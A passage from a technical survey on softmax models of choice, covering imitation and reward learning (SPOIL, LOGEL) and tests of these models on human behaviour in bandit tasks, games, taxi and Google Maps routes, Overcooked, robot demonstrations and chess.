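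LOGEL was also tested on two simulated robots, an arm that reaches for a target and a hopping robot. It found a useful reward for both, although training the arm with the inferred reward was slower. The older method failed on the hopping robot, but it had to learn its reward with a neural network, while LOGEL started from a few well-chosen features. All the learners were programs, so the results do not show how closely people follow a gradient as they learn.

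### A critic that looks for the expert's advantage

An imitator may only need to perform as well as the expert, whatever the reward is. The algorithm SPOIL, from Moulin and colleagues, trains a softmax actor for this purpose, using a critic and a fixed set of expert data. For a policy $\pi$ and a proposed set of action values $Q$, define

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[Q(s,a) - \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, Q(s,b)\Big].$$

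This measures how much better the expert's actions are than the actor's, in the states that the expert visits. If $Q$ is the actor's true action value, $Q^\pi$, then $\mathcal{L}$ equals the actor's shortfall in expected reward (up to a factor of $1-\gamma$). The true values are unknown because the reward is unknown. SPOIL therefore uses the worst case, repeating two steps:

1. The critic chooses the values $Q_k$, from a permitted class, that most favour the expert over the current actor.
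2. The actor makes a softmax update, $\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q_k(s,a)}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

If the expert has almost no advantage over the actor even under the critic least favourable to the actor, the actor performs nearly as well as the expert under the true reward, provided that the class of permitted critics contains the true values.

The motorway driver with twenty recorded encounters saves 1.1 minutes and takes a risk of 0.6 on average. The actor starts by choosing uniformly, so both features average 0.33. The critic's values are linear in the features, with a weight vector of length 1. The critic points this vector along the difference between the driver's averages and the actor's, (0.77, 0.27), which gives weights of (0.94, 0.33). With $\eta = 0.5$, the update raises the actor's probability of overtaking from 33% to 65%.

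The actor now saves 1.17 minutes and takes a risk of 0.65, both slightly more than the driver. The critic reverses direction and sets the weights to (−0.80, −0.60), which penalise saving time. The actor uses these weights to correct its behaviour, but they are not estimates of what the driver wants. SPOIL averages out such swings by returning a policy picked at random from all the rounds.

The softmax update keeps the actor from overreacting to any one critic. Moulin and colleagues prove that after $K$ rounds, with a suitable step size, the average advantage that the critics find is at most

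$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log A}{K}}$$

plus an error from the limited data, where $A$ is the number of actions. Because of the logarithm, going from 3 actions to 1,000 multiplies the required number of rounds by only about six.

With $d$ features and linear value functions, the amount of expert data needed for a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $d/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the shortfall takes four times as much data. For more general classes of value functions, the proof requires data growing as $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving the shortfall takes sixteen times as much. The guarantee does not depend on how complicated the expert's policy is. The actor follows a softmax policy, but the expert need not do so or even behave consistently over time, because the calculation uses only the states she visited and the actions she took.

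The guarantee instead assumes that the permitted class contains the true action values of *every* policy. Whether this holds depends on the environment. It fails for the driver who prefers the middle following distance, where the five distances are again worth 0, 1, 4, 3 and 2, because these values are not linear in distance. The guarantee therefore does not apply, and a critic that is linear in distance cannot distinguish her from an actor that chooses uniformly. Both choose a distance of 3 on average, although she earns 2.9 on average and the actor earns 2.

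With linear values, SPOIL is closer to behavioural cloning than its description suggests. The feature difference that its critic uses equals the gradient of a linear softmax's average log-likelihood, so the actor increases the same likelihood that behavioural cloning maximises, in steps of fixed length. At the maximum, every linear critic gives the policy and the expert the same average value on the recorded data. A cloned linear softmax should therefore achieve about the same return as SPOIL's actor, under the same assumption about values.

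This helps to explain an experiment in which SPOIL did much better than behavioural cloning. Moulin and colleagues built an environment with 500 states, 1,000 actions and only 7 features. One expert was a linear softmax, and the other was a neural network trained to imitate the first. SPOIL did well with both. Cloning the second expert with a neural network worked much less well, although the clone gave the recorded actions probabilities close to 1, a sign of overfitting. Since the second expert was itself an imitation of a linear softmax, cloning it with a linear softmax might have worked too. Moulin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose an environment simpler than the class of policies, and expect cloning to do better when the class of policies is simpler than the environment.

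They also tested a neural-network version on three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. It outperformed behavioural cloning and roughly matched IQ-Learn, a leading method that also learns action values from expert data. The proofs do not cover these tests, because the critic took one gradient step per round instead of finding the worst case, and a standard deep-learning method replaced the exact softmax update.

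## How well softmax rules fit human choices in experiments and games

In a laboratory, experimenters set the payoffs and record every outcome a person sees, so they can test a softmax model more directly than they could with drivers or dam operators. The usual test is a *bandit task*, named after casino slot machines, in which a participant repeatedly chooses among a few options with uncertain payoffs and must learn from experience which is best.

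Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe the standard model using two machines, one of which pays out on 20% of plays and the other on 80%. After each play, the learner moves the estimated value of the chosen machine towards the reward $r$:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,(r - Q(a)),$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. A softmax with inverse temperature $\beta$ turns the current estimates into probabilities for the next choice. Researchers then look for the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the participant's whole sequence of choices most probable.

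Adding parameters to a model almost always improves its fit to the data used to estimate them, so a fair comparison uses choices held out from fitting. Researchers often report the geometric average of the probabilities the model assigned to those choices. With four options, guessing uniformly at random gives an average of 25%.

A second check is to simulate the task with the fitted model making every choice. When a model predicts a person's next choice, it uses that person's real earlier choices, so it can predict well even if it would behave quite differently in a simulation.

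### Why β trades off against the learning rate

Suppose one machine pays 1 every time and the learner has not yet tried the other, so its estimate is still zero. One learner has $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 5$, and another has $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 2$. Their probabilities of playing the paying machine again are:

| Rewards so far | α = 0.1, β = 5 | α = 0.25, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
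| 5 | 89% | 82% |
| 20 | 99% | 88% |

After one reward the estimate is $\alpha$, so the choice depends only on the product $\alpha\beta$, which is 0.5 for both learners. A slow learner who chooses consistently therefore at first behaves just like a fast learner who chooses erratically. Telling them apart takes more trials, and may be impossible in a short or badly designed task. *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* reports that, in a task with deterministic outcomes, the two parameters were so negatively correlated that the models could not estimate them independently. The researchers fixed the learning rate at 0.06 for everyone and checked their results with six other values.

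*Parameter recovery* tests how accurately a model's parameters can be estimated in a given experiment. Researchers simulate learners with known parameters, fit the model to the simulated choices and compare the estimates with the true values. Wilson and Collins did this with 1,000 simulated learners who made 1,000 choices each. The estimates were fairly good, but those of $\beta$ were most accurate between 1 and 10. Above that range behaviour is nearly deterministic, so very different values of $\beta$ produce almost the same choices. *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* examines a task in which the better option changes without warning. It suggests that separate learning rates for wins and losses make it especially hard to recover the model that produced the data. Its simulations also favoured models that scale the rewards over models that put the scale in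 the softmax.

Wilson and Collins warn that even a successful recovery is a best case, because it assumes that people choose as the model describes.

### The measured gap in a four-armed bandit

Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, collected 617,871 choices from 862 people. Each person chose among four options that paid between 1 and 100 points, with payoffs that drifted over 150 rounds. The researchers compared many versions of the standard model, and the best one also let the values of unchosen options decay and gave the last choice a bonus or penalty. They then replaced its parts with neural networks, one at a time, and tested every model on people it had not been fitted to:

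| Model | What it allows | Predictive accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best handcrafted model | Linear value updates, forgetting, repetition | 60.6% |
| RL-ANN | Value and repetition updates of any shape | 60.8% |
| Context-ANN | Updates that depend on the other options too | 65.4% |
| Memory-ANN | Separate memories of past rewards and past choices | 68.3% |
| Recurrent neural network | Almost any dependence on the past | 68.3% |

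The handcrafted model closes about four fifths of the gap between guessing and the best network. The remaining gap is weak evidence about the softmax formula, because the networks also use a softmax to turn scores into probabilities, and any set of positive probabilities is a softmax of some scores. The model falls short in its theory of where the scores come from, which is a problem for an analyst who wants to interpret the scores as values.

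Simulations showed patterns in human choices that the handcrafted model misses. Given the same latest reward, people were more likely to repeat an option if its previous reward had been lower, as if they expected the improvement to continue. A running average has the opposite effect, because a higher earlier reward raises it. People also sometimes tried all four options in turn before settling on one again, about twice as often as RL-ANN did. Softmax models represent such systematic checking as a series of unrelated random choices. People's runs of a single option were also longer than RL-ANN's, averaging 6.9 choices against 4.5.

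Eckstein and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all participants. A network can infer what sort of player someone is from their early choices, so part of its advantage may come from adjusting to differences between people. Additional analyses showed that this adjustment does not fully explain the main results, but it may still contribute to them.

*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler account of people's choices in a four-option task of this kind. A language model wrote and revised short programs, and an evolutionary algorithm kept those that predicted the choices best. In the resulting models, the latest reward replaces the chosen option's old value (a learning rate of 1), while the values of the other options drift towards a recent average of all rewards. A high reward on the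 last round should therefore make people more likely to repeat their choice, and high rewards on earlier rounds should make them more likely to switch. The researchers then found this pattern in the data.

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, questions whether people in such experiments learn values by this kind of gradual averaging at all. In seven datasets with 594 people, the best explanation combined a fast working memory with a slow habit process that strengthens a response whether or not it was rewarded. This combination can easily be mistaken for value learning, because someone who remembers the right answers gives them often, which makes the habit strongest for the rewarded responses.

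### What the fitted randomness contains

In the standard model, $\beta$ captures all the variation in choices that the values do not explain. Findling, Skvortsova and colleagues (2019), in *Computational noise in reward-guided learning drives behavioral variability in volatile environments*, separated noise in choosing from noise in learning. In their model, each update of a value includes a random error that tends to be larger when the outcome is more surprising. They found that most choices of an apparently inferior option came from these errors rather than deliberate exploration.

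Learning errors persist across trials. With a learning rate of 0.3, 70% of an error in an option's estimated value remains after that option's next update, and 49% after the second. A participant who has overestimated an option will therefore choose it several times in a row, whereas under softmax each mistake is independent of the last.

Noise in learning and noise in choice can move in opposite directions. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* (2023) reports a condition in which people chose more variably but learned more precisely than in the other two conditions. A single fitted $\beta$ would mix the two changes. *Noise in Cognition* (2025) reviews similar evidence from a task in which people combined several uncertain cues into one answer. Noise in combining the cues accounted for almost all departures from ideal performance, while noise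 in seeing them or in choosing a response added little.

Some apparent noise in people's choices may be systematic. An ideal learner raises the learning rate when payoffs keep changing and lowers it when they are merely noisy. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (2025) finds that people made the first adjustment but, on average, not the second. An analyst who assumed ideal learning would count the resulting errors as randomness, although they follow from a consistent rule.

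Lapses of attention can also make a softmax fit poorly. Suppose someone follows a softmax with $\beta = 2$ but picks between two options at random on 10% of trials. When one option is worth 1 more than the other, she chooses it 84% of the time, which suggests a $\beta$ of 1.7. When it is worth 5 more, she chooses it 95% of the time, which suggests a $\beta$ of 0.6. No single $\beta$ fits both cases, and she looks more careless when the decision is easier. Modellers usually add a fixed lapse rate to correct for this, but lapses may also cluster in time. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) found that mice making perceptual decisions alternated between an engaged state and biased states that lasted for tens or hundreds of trials.

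The tendency to repeat choices is the most obvious source of error in inferred values. Suppose a person has no preference between two options but repeats her last choice 73% of the time. Over a short record, she will usually seem to prefer the option she started with. Wilson and Collins model this tendency with a *choice kernel*, a running count of recent choices that enters the softmax alongside the values. The kernel may change too gradually, however. In some of the programs that Kasenberg and colleagues discovered, a single different choice removes the tendency to repeat, however long the run before it, and the data support this.

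### Learned values or learned preferences

A softmax rule can also use preferences that a person learns directly, instead of estimated values, as the actor does in actor-critic methods. In most bandit tasks, value learners and preference learners behave alike. Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw (2011) separated them by also telling people what the option they had rejected would have paid. A value learner compares each payoff with the one expected from that option, while a learner of relative preferences needs only the difference between the two payoffs. Activity in the striatum, a brain region involved in learning from reward, rose with the reward people obtained and fell with the one they missed, but did not depend on the reward they expected. People's choices also fitted the preference account.

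Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021) review this and other evidence in *Value-free reinforcement learning* and argue that policy-gradient models explain it more simply than value-based ones. A later experiment with mice, reported in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023), supports their argument. A policy-learning model fitted data from nine mice better than a value-learning model with the same number of parameters, although the mice were learning when to respond to a cue, not choosing among options.

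Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that policy-gradient models are not free of values. The policy gradient theorem weights each update by the action's value, so a learner needs some estimate of that value to learn, even if it doesn't need one to act. This is hard to see in bandit tasks, where an action's value is just its expected immediate reward. They also dispute the claim that policy-gradient models are simpler. Such a model may have fewer parameters to fit, but in its common form the learner has to remember an entire sequence of actions and rewards before updating.

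Their argument does not establish what the fitted scores measure. If people store preferences, a large fitted $\beta$ may reflect long practice rather than a good sense of what the options are worth, as it did for the program that learned to overtake.

### When another option changes the odds

Researchers can test IIA in tasks with three or more options by adding or removing one. Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky (1992) offered people either $6 or an elegant Cross pen, and 36% took the pen. When a less attractive pen was also available, hardly anyone chose it, but the Cross pen's share rose to 46%, an example of the *attraction effect*. The odds of choosing the Cross pen over the money rose from 0.56 to 0.88, whereas under IIA they would have stayed the same.

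In the *compromise effect*, people favour middle options. Participants in a study from the same paper split evenly between a cheap camera and a better one. When a third, much more expensive camera was added, 57% chose the middle one and 22% the cheapest, so the odds of choosing the middle camera over the cheapest rose from even to 2.6 to 1. In the *similarity effect*, which the red and blue buses illustrate, a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles.

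Nested logit can account for similarity effects but not the attraction effect, because no random utility model allows an added option to raise an existing option's share, as happened with the Cross pen. Matějka and McKay's model allows this, but only when the new option makes it worthwhile for the chooser to gather more information.

It is less certain how often the attraction effect occurs outside such experiments. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) found it when they described the options with numbers, but it mostly disappeared when people saw pictures or tried the products. Yang and Lynn (2014) made 91 attempts to produce it and got a reliable effect in only 11. Huber, Payne and Puto, who first reported the effect in 1982, replied that it requires people to notice that one option is clearly worse than another and not to have a strong preference already, and that many of the failed tests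 did not meet these conditions. A driver does not see the road as a table of attributes, so there is little reason to expect large attraction effects in her behaviour. Similarity is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on how the options are presented.

### Games between softmax players

In a game, the value of an action depends on what the other players do. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey (1995) proposed *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each player follows a softmax over expected payoffs and those expectations take the other players' randomness into account:

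$$\pi_i(a) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \pi_{-i}}[u_i(a,b)]\big).$$

Here $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff and $\pi_{-i}$ is the other players' policies. As $\beta$ grows, the solution approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

A game from Goeree and Holt (2001) shows what this adds. One player chooses Top or Bottom while the other chooses Left or Right. The first player earns 320 cents for Top and Left, 80 for Bottom and Right, and 40 otherwise. The second player earns 40 cents in those two named cases and 80 otherwise. In the Nash equilibrium, the first player chooses Top half the time, because only that keeps the second player indifferent. The size of the 320-cent prize makes no difference. The softmax equilibrium depends on $\beta$ (per cent of a dollar):

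| | Top | Left |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| β = 0.01 | 74% | 45% |
| β = 0.03 | 85% | 30% |
| β = 0.1 | 71% | 15% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 12.5% |
| Observed | 96% | 16% |

Unlike the Nash equilibrium, the softmax equilibrium correctly predicts that the large prize draws people to Top. But no value of $\beta$ raises the share choosing Top much above 85%. We can match both observed figures exactly by giving the first player a $\beta$ about six times the second player's, but that uses two parameters to fit two numbers.

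Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) prove in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that a quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any single game if the analyst may choose the distribution of the noise. For example, suppose one action is worth 1 less than another, and noise adds 2 to the worse action's apparent advantage 90% of the time and subtracts 18 the other 10%. The noise averages zero, but the worse action looks better 90% of the time.

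Goeree, Holt and Palfrey answered an early version of this objection in 2005 with *regular* quantal response equilibrium. They require that better actions be more probable and that raising an action's payoff make that action more probable. These conditions rule out the perverse noise in the example and give predictions without specifying a formula. In the game above, the probability of Top must be over 50%, and the probability of Left must be between 12.5% and 50%. The observed choices satisfy both conditions, so they count against a softmax with a common $\beta$ but not against the broader idea that people make costly mistakes less often. An analyst can easily test the softmax itself by estimating $\beta$ in one game and keeping it fixed in the next.

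### Predictors trained on large datasets

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices between nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles. They relaxed classical theories step by step, replacing fixed formulas with neural networks. Models that valued each gamble separately and then compared the values did worse than models in which a gamble's value could depend on the alternative. So a softmax over separate values missed a systematic part of people's choices, even with a very flexible account of how they value money and risk.

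Even a large dataset can be unrepresentative. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, found that these online participants split their choices almost equally between gambles even when one was plainly better. A network trained on laboratory choices predicted the online data much better once the researchers added structured decision noise. A network trained on such online data may therefore be learning partly how inattentive the participants were.

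Binz and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to many kinds of task with *Centaur*, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 that they fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices from 160 experiments. For people who were not in its training data, Centaur's average negative log-likelihood per choice was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialised cognitive models, many of which end in a softmax. The geometric mean probability of people's actual choices was therefore about 64% under Centaur and 57% under the specialised models. This gap is similar in size to the one in the four-armed bandit.

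Critics question what Centaur's advantage means. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* reports that Centaur still predicted people's original answers fairly well in some tasks after the researchers removed or changed the instructions. Apparently, it can use regularities in a sequence of choices without relying on the task description. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova and colleagues (2025) let Centaur play by itself, and its behaviour diverged from people's even where it predicted their next choices well. These results don't weaken the evidence that the softmax models miss predictable structure, but they make Centaur a poor guide to what that structure is.

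The programs from Kasenberg and colleagues are easier to learn from. On the human bandit data, their best-fitting programs beat the handcrafted model by 5.8 percentage points and came within a point of the neural network. On bandit data from rats, flies and monkeys, the improvement was only about half a point. The best-fitting programs were long and nearly unreadable. But after a second round of evolution that rewarded simplicity, the simplest programs were on average less complex than the handcrafted models, and 54 of the 58 programs tested still predicted choices significantly better.

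## How well softmax models predict people in sequential tasks

In driving, cooking or chess, each action changes the choices that follow, unlike in a bandit task, where the same machines are available next round whichever one a participant plays. A softmax model of these sequential tasks therefore also needs a theory of how people plan.

### Taxi routes and Google Maps

Ziebart and colleagues tested their trajectory model on the GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. They discarded trips that were very short, circular or noisy, fitted the models to a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing. The reward was linear in 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns. Each model predicted a trip's route from its start and destination.

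A baseline that chose the fastest route from road speeds alone did fairly well. On average, its route shared 72% of its distance with the driver's, and on 43% of trips the two matched almost completely (at least 90% of the distance). The trajectory model raised these figures to 79% and 53%. The best route under the weights learned with a softmax over $Q^*$ reached 78% and 51%. So almost eight of the ten percentage points gained in near-complete matches came from learning what drivers care about, and about two came from the choice between the two kinds of softmax.

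The choice of model made more difference to the predicted probabilities. The trajectory model gave the drivers' routes 2.9 times the probability that the softmax over $Q^*$ gave them, on a geometric average. Part of this advantage may be artificial, because Ziebart and colleagues fitted the trajectory model over a limited set of reasonably good routes, which leaves more probability for each one. In a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), they used the taxi data to predict a driver's next turn and to infer the destination from the part of the route already driven.

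Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, repeated the comparison on a far larger scale. They had 110 million trips for training and 10 million for testing, on a road network with about 200 million states. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the whole route. The table shows the results for nine cities, with the best reward model for each method:

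| Method | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-set penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Maximum margin (treats the driver's route as the best one) | 48.5% | 52.3% |
| Softmax over $Q^*$ | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| Softmax over whole routes | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| Mixed method | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Barnes and colleagues introduced the mixed method, which applies the softmax to every possible path over the next few road segments and assumes the best route after that. With a horizon of one segment it is the softmax over $Q^*$, and with an unlimited horizon it is the trajectory model. A horizon of ten gave the best accuracy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan the same way, weighing all the nearby possibilities and approximating the rest. The evidence for this is weak, since the mixed method leads the next-best method by only 0.2 points in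 each column and the threshold for statistical significance was a lenient 12%.

The mixed method, trained on the whole world's roads, predicted 49.6% of car routes exactly, compared with 42.8% for the fastest route with penalties. This is the relative improvement of about 16% that the paper reports. The 24% improvement it reports for two-wheelers is for the nine cities.

### Predicting a route and explaining it

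The most accurate reward models for Google Maps include a separate parameter for every road segment, about 360 million in total. For the trajectory model, adding these parameters to a linear reward raised accuracy on car routes from 45.2% to 49.2%, a larger gain than from any switch between kinds of softmax. But such a parameter can reflect almost anything about a road. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a segment as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers kept using the road, so the model learned a large positive reward for that segment. This reward improves the model's predictions by correcting an error in the map, not by capturing a preference of the drivers.

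Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users want. All the trips in their data also came from people using Google Maps for navigation, many of whom were presumably following its directions. The learned rewards may therefore partly reflect the app's earlier recommendations.

Applying a reward in a new place is one way to test whether it captures people's aims. When Barnes and colleagues applied the rewards learned in one region to another, the predictions got worse. They take this as a sign that preferences differ between regions, but local errors in the map would have the same effect.

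A model can also assign very poor probabilities even if it often picks the right route. With one parameter per segment added to the linear reward, the trajectory model predicted more car routes correctly than with a neural-network reward (49.2% against 45.4%), but its average negative log-likelihood was much worse (26.7 against 3.7, where lower is better). Multiplying all the rewards by ten leaves the best route unchanged but greatly changes the probabilities. The ranking is enough for an app that recommends one route, but an analyst who treats departures from the best route as evidence about the driver also needs accurate probabilities.

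### Five seconds on the highway

A driver's choices of lane and speed are harder to list than routes. In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) assume that drivers imagine a few smooth trajectories for the next five seconds and choose among them by a softmax. Their program generates roughly 30 candidates by combining up to three lanes with target speeds within 5 metres per second of the current speed. The reward covers speed, comfort, risk and how much the manoeuvre makes other cars brake.

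They used recordings of morning traffic on a 640-metre section of US Highway 101 and tested their models on 100 vehicles. They measured the distance between the car's actual position after five seconds and the nearest of the model's three most probable trajectories:

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Softmax with a separate reward for each driver | 2.07 m |
| Softmax with one reward for all drivers | 2.68 m |
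| Standard car-following and lane-change rules | 4.50 m |
| Constant speed | 4.99 m |

The comparison favours the softmax models because they had three attempts at each prediction, while the other two models had one. It may also exaggerate the benefit of personal rewards. Each car was on the recorded section for only 50 to 70 seconds, which Huang and colleagues divided into 50 five-second segments, so the segments must overlap heavily. They randomly chose 35 segments for training and used the other 15 for testing, so the training data for each personal model included much of the driving it was tested on.

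The models were also given the surrounding cars' actual future paths, except when the driver's own manoeuvre forced those cars to brake. When Huang and colleagues replaced these paths with forecasts, the error rose to 2.32 metres for personal rewards and 2.72 for the shared one. How people drive also depends on the effect on other drivers. Leaving this effect out of the reward made the predictions worse, especially with the shared reward, whose error rose from 2.68 to 3.41 metres.

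Huang and colleagues caution that their reward only ranks the candidates their program generates and may not work as an ordinary reward for a car that plans its own actions. Nobody knows the true rewards of these drivers, or of the highway drivers whose aims researchers inferred with Σ-GIRL.

### People who repeat their mistakes

In a game, researchers know the goal, so they can test the choice rule separately from the inferred reward. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) used Overcooked, a video game in which two players share a small kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as they can. The data were recordings of pairs of people playing for about three minutes in three kitchen layouts. Each model had to predict a player's next action from the game so far.

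A standard softmax model, based on soft action values, was no more accurate than random guessing in any of the three layouts. A cloned policy trained on other people's games did much better. However, most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing. When Laidlaw and Dragan left these out, the softmax model improved but still did worse than the cloned policy. They also set $\beta$ to 10 rather than fitting it to human play, because a simulated player with a lower value earned almost nothing. Since $\beta = 0$ is random guessing, a fitted $\beta$ could not have done worse than guessing on the data used to fit it.

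Laidlaw and Dragan attribute the failure to the assumption that errors are independent, since a player who walks the long way round a counter once will probably do it again.

They illustrate the problem with a commuter who can walk to work by route A, B or C, with rewards of 4, 5 and 1. With $\beta = 1$, the softmax model gives route B a probability of 72%. Suppose she takes route A four days in a row. If we already know her rewards, those choices give the model nothing to update, so it still predicts route B with 72% probability on the fifth day.

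Their remedy is to apply the softmax to whole policies. They assume that each person has a fixed policy $\pi$, drawn at random with probability

$$p(\pi) \propto \exp\big(\beta J(\pi)\big),$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total reward. Good policies are more common, but a person with a mediocre one keeps it. Each observed action therefore tells us something about the person's policy, and Bayes' theorem turns this into a better prediction of the next one.

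In the commuter's case, a policy is a set of three probabilities, one for each route. If all such sets are equally likely before we take the rewards into account, the predictions change as follows:

| Days on which she took route A | Softmax: A next | Policy distribution: A next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 35% |
| 1 | 27% | 52% |
| 2 | 27% | 62% |
| 3 | 27% | 68% |
| 4 | 27% | 73% |

The policy distribution assigns a probability of 7.7% to four days of route A, about 15 times the softmax's probability. Before the first day, however, it gives route B a probability of only 46%, because many mixed policies have nearly as high an expected reward as always taking B. The same $\beta$ therefore has to be interpreted differently in the two models.

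A whole game has far too many possible policies for exact calculation. Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes the state and a list of 1,000 random numbers and returns action probabilities, so each list represents one policy. They then generated games from 50,000 of these policies and trained a second network on those games to predict the next action from the earlier ones. Neither network needed human data for training. Giving more weight to policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state predicted people better than weighting all policies equally.

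The resulting model predicted people's actions almost as well as the cloned policy. Its accuracy was slightly lower when "stay" actions were excluded. A version without reward information did just as well with "stay" actions included, but only because it had learned to predict "stay". It did badly when those actions were excluded, so the goal of the game does help to predict how people play.

Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners for each model of the human player. Partners trained with the policy distribution worked better with simulated people than partners trained with the softmax model. Giving the partners a memory of the person's earlier actions made little difference, although the method's main attraction was that it could adapt to a person's habits. They suspect that partners with a memory are hard to train.

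The commuter example assumes that we know her reward. If we did not, we could not tell from four days of route A alone whether she prefers it or takes it out of habit.

### Movements that are nearly the same

A robot arm can carry a cup around a laptop in infinitely many ways, most of which differ by a few millimetres. A softmax over trajectories counts each one separately, which is a continuous form of the red bus/blue bus problem. If there is more room on the right, more trajectories pass on that side, so the model predicts that people will usually go right even if they don't care which side they take.

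Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for this by dividing each trajectory's weight by the number of similar ones:

$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi, \xi')}.$$

The similarity $s(\xi, \xi')$ is highest when two trajectories have the same features and falls towards zero as their features move apart. If three trajectories are nearly identical, each has a denominator of about 3, so together they count as one. If every trajectory is very different from the rest, the rule is the ordinary softmax. The rule needs only a smooth measure of distance, not the groups that a nested logit requires, but the analyst still has to choose the features that define the distance.

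In an online study, people chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. One group of 40 people chose between equally long paths on the left and right, and 47.5% of them went left. Another group of 37 had the same two paths plus two more on the right, which were just as long and very similar to the original right-hand path. The softmax predicts that the share going left should fall to 23%. If the three right-hand paths count as one option, the share should stay at 47.5%. The actual share was 41%.

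The result differed significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS prediction. The observed share was 41%, but with 37 people, the true share could plausibly be between about 25% and 57%. Taken at face value, 41% suggests that people treated the three right-hand paths as very similar but not identical, and a nested logit with $\sigma$ of about 0.75 would match it. People also preferred one of these paths to the other two, which neither model predicted.

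Bobu and colleagues simulated demonstrations from both models to see how the correction affects inferred rewards. Each model recovered the true reward better when the simulated people followed it, so the right choice depends on how people behave. The softmax gives a demonstration with many close alternatives a low probability under every reward, so it learns too little from that demonstration, and it learns too much from one with few close alternatives.

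In a final experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a mug, for example keeping it away from a laptop. The arm has too many possible trajectories to list, so the program compared each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. In the laptop task, with samples of 10 to 100 trajectories, the rewards inferred with LESS varied less from one sample to another than those inferred with the softmax. With 300 or more, there was no significant difference. This result does not show that the rewards inferred with LESS were closer to what people wanted.

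### Chess moves and ratings

Chess has records of millions of human decisions, a known goal, and computer programs that can evaluate every legal move. It also has a widely used measure of skill, the Elo rating, which rises when a player wins and falls when they lose. Masters are rated about 2200 or more, grandmasters usually above 2500, and recent world champions about 2800.

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, asked how a player's rating relates to the probability of choosing each move. They collected tournament games between players of nearly equal rating, at levels from 1600 to 2700. The program Rybka 3 evaluated up to 50 moves in each position. If move $i$ is worth $\delta_i$ less than the best one, its weight in their model is

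$$y_i = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{\delta_i}{s}\right)^c\right).$$

With $c = 1$, dividing each weight by the sum of the weights would give an ordinary softmax with $\beta = 1/s$. *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017), a blog post about the model, explains that $s$ matters most for small differences in value, while $c$ controls how often a player makes large mistakes. Lower $s$ and higher $c$ both mean better play.

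Regan and Haworth found that another way of turning weights into probabilities fit better. They give a move with weight $y_i$ the probability $p_i = p_0^{1/y_i}$, where $p_0$ is the probability of the best move, and solve for the $p_0$ that makes the probabilities sum to one. This rule violates IIA because adding moves can change the odds between two existing ones. If a position has two moves and the second is worse by exactly $s$, the player chooses the best move 67% of the time, at odds of 2 to 1. Adding two more moves as bad as the second raises the odds of the best move over the second to 3.2 to 1. The rule's better fit is therefore indirect evidence that IIA fails in chess.

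Regan and Haworth also had to adjust the values, because players make larger errors, as the program measures them, when one side is far ahead. A player who is winning easily has little reason to care about an extra pawn. They scale each loss so that dropping from an even position to one pawn behind counts as 0.69, while dropping from three pawns ahead to two counts as 0.29.

With these changes, the fitted parameters vary smoothly with the players' ratings. The values of $s$ ranged from 0.07 to 0.16 and beyond, and those of $c$ from 0.43 to 0.545. In this sense, a stronger player resembles a softmax chooser with a higher $\beta$. But the measurement is less reliable for the strongest players. Slides for *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* recommend using a program rated 200 to 400 points above the players it evaluates, whereas Regan and Haworth estimate that Rybka played at about 2650 to 2700 at the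 depth they used. Some of the best players' moves may therefore look like errors only because Rybka evaluated them incorrectly.

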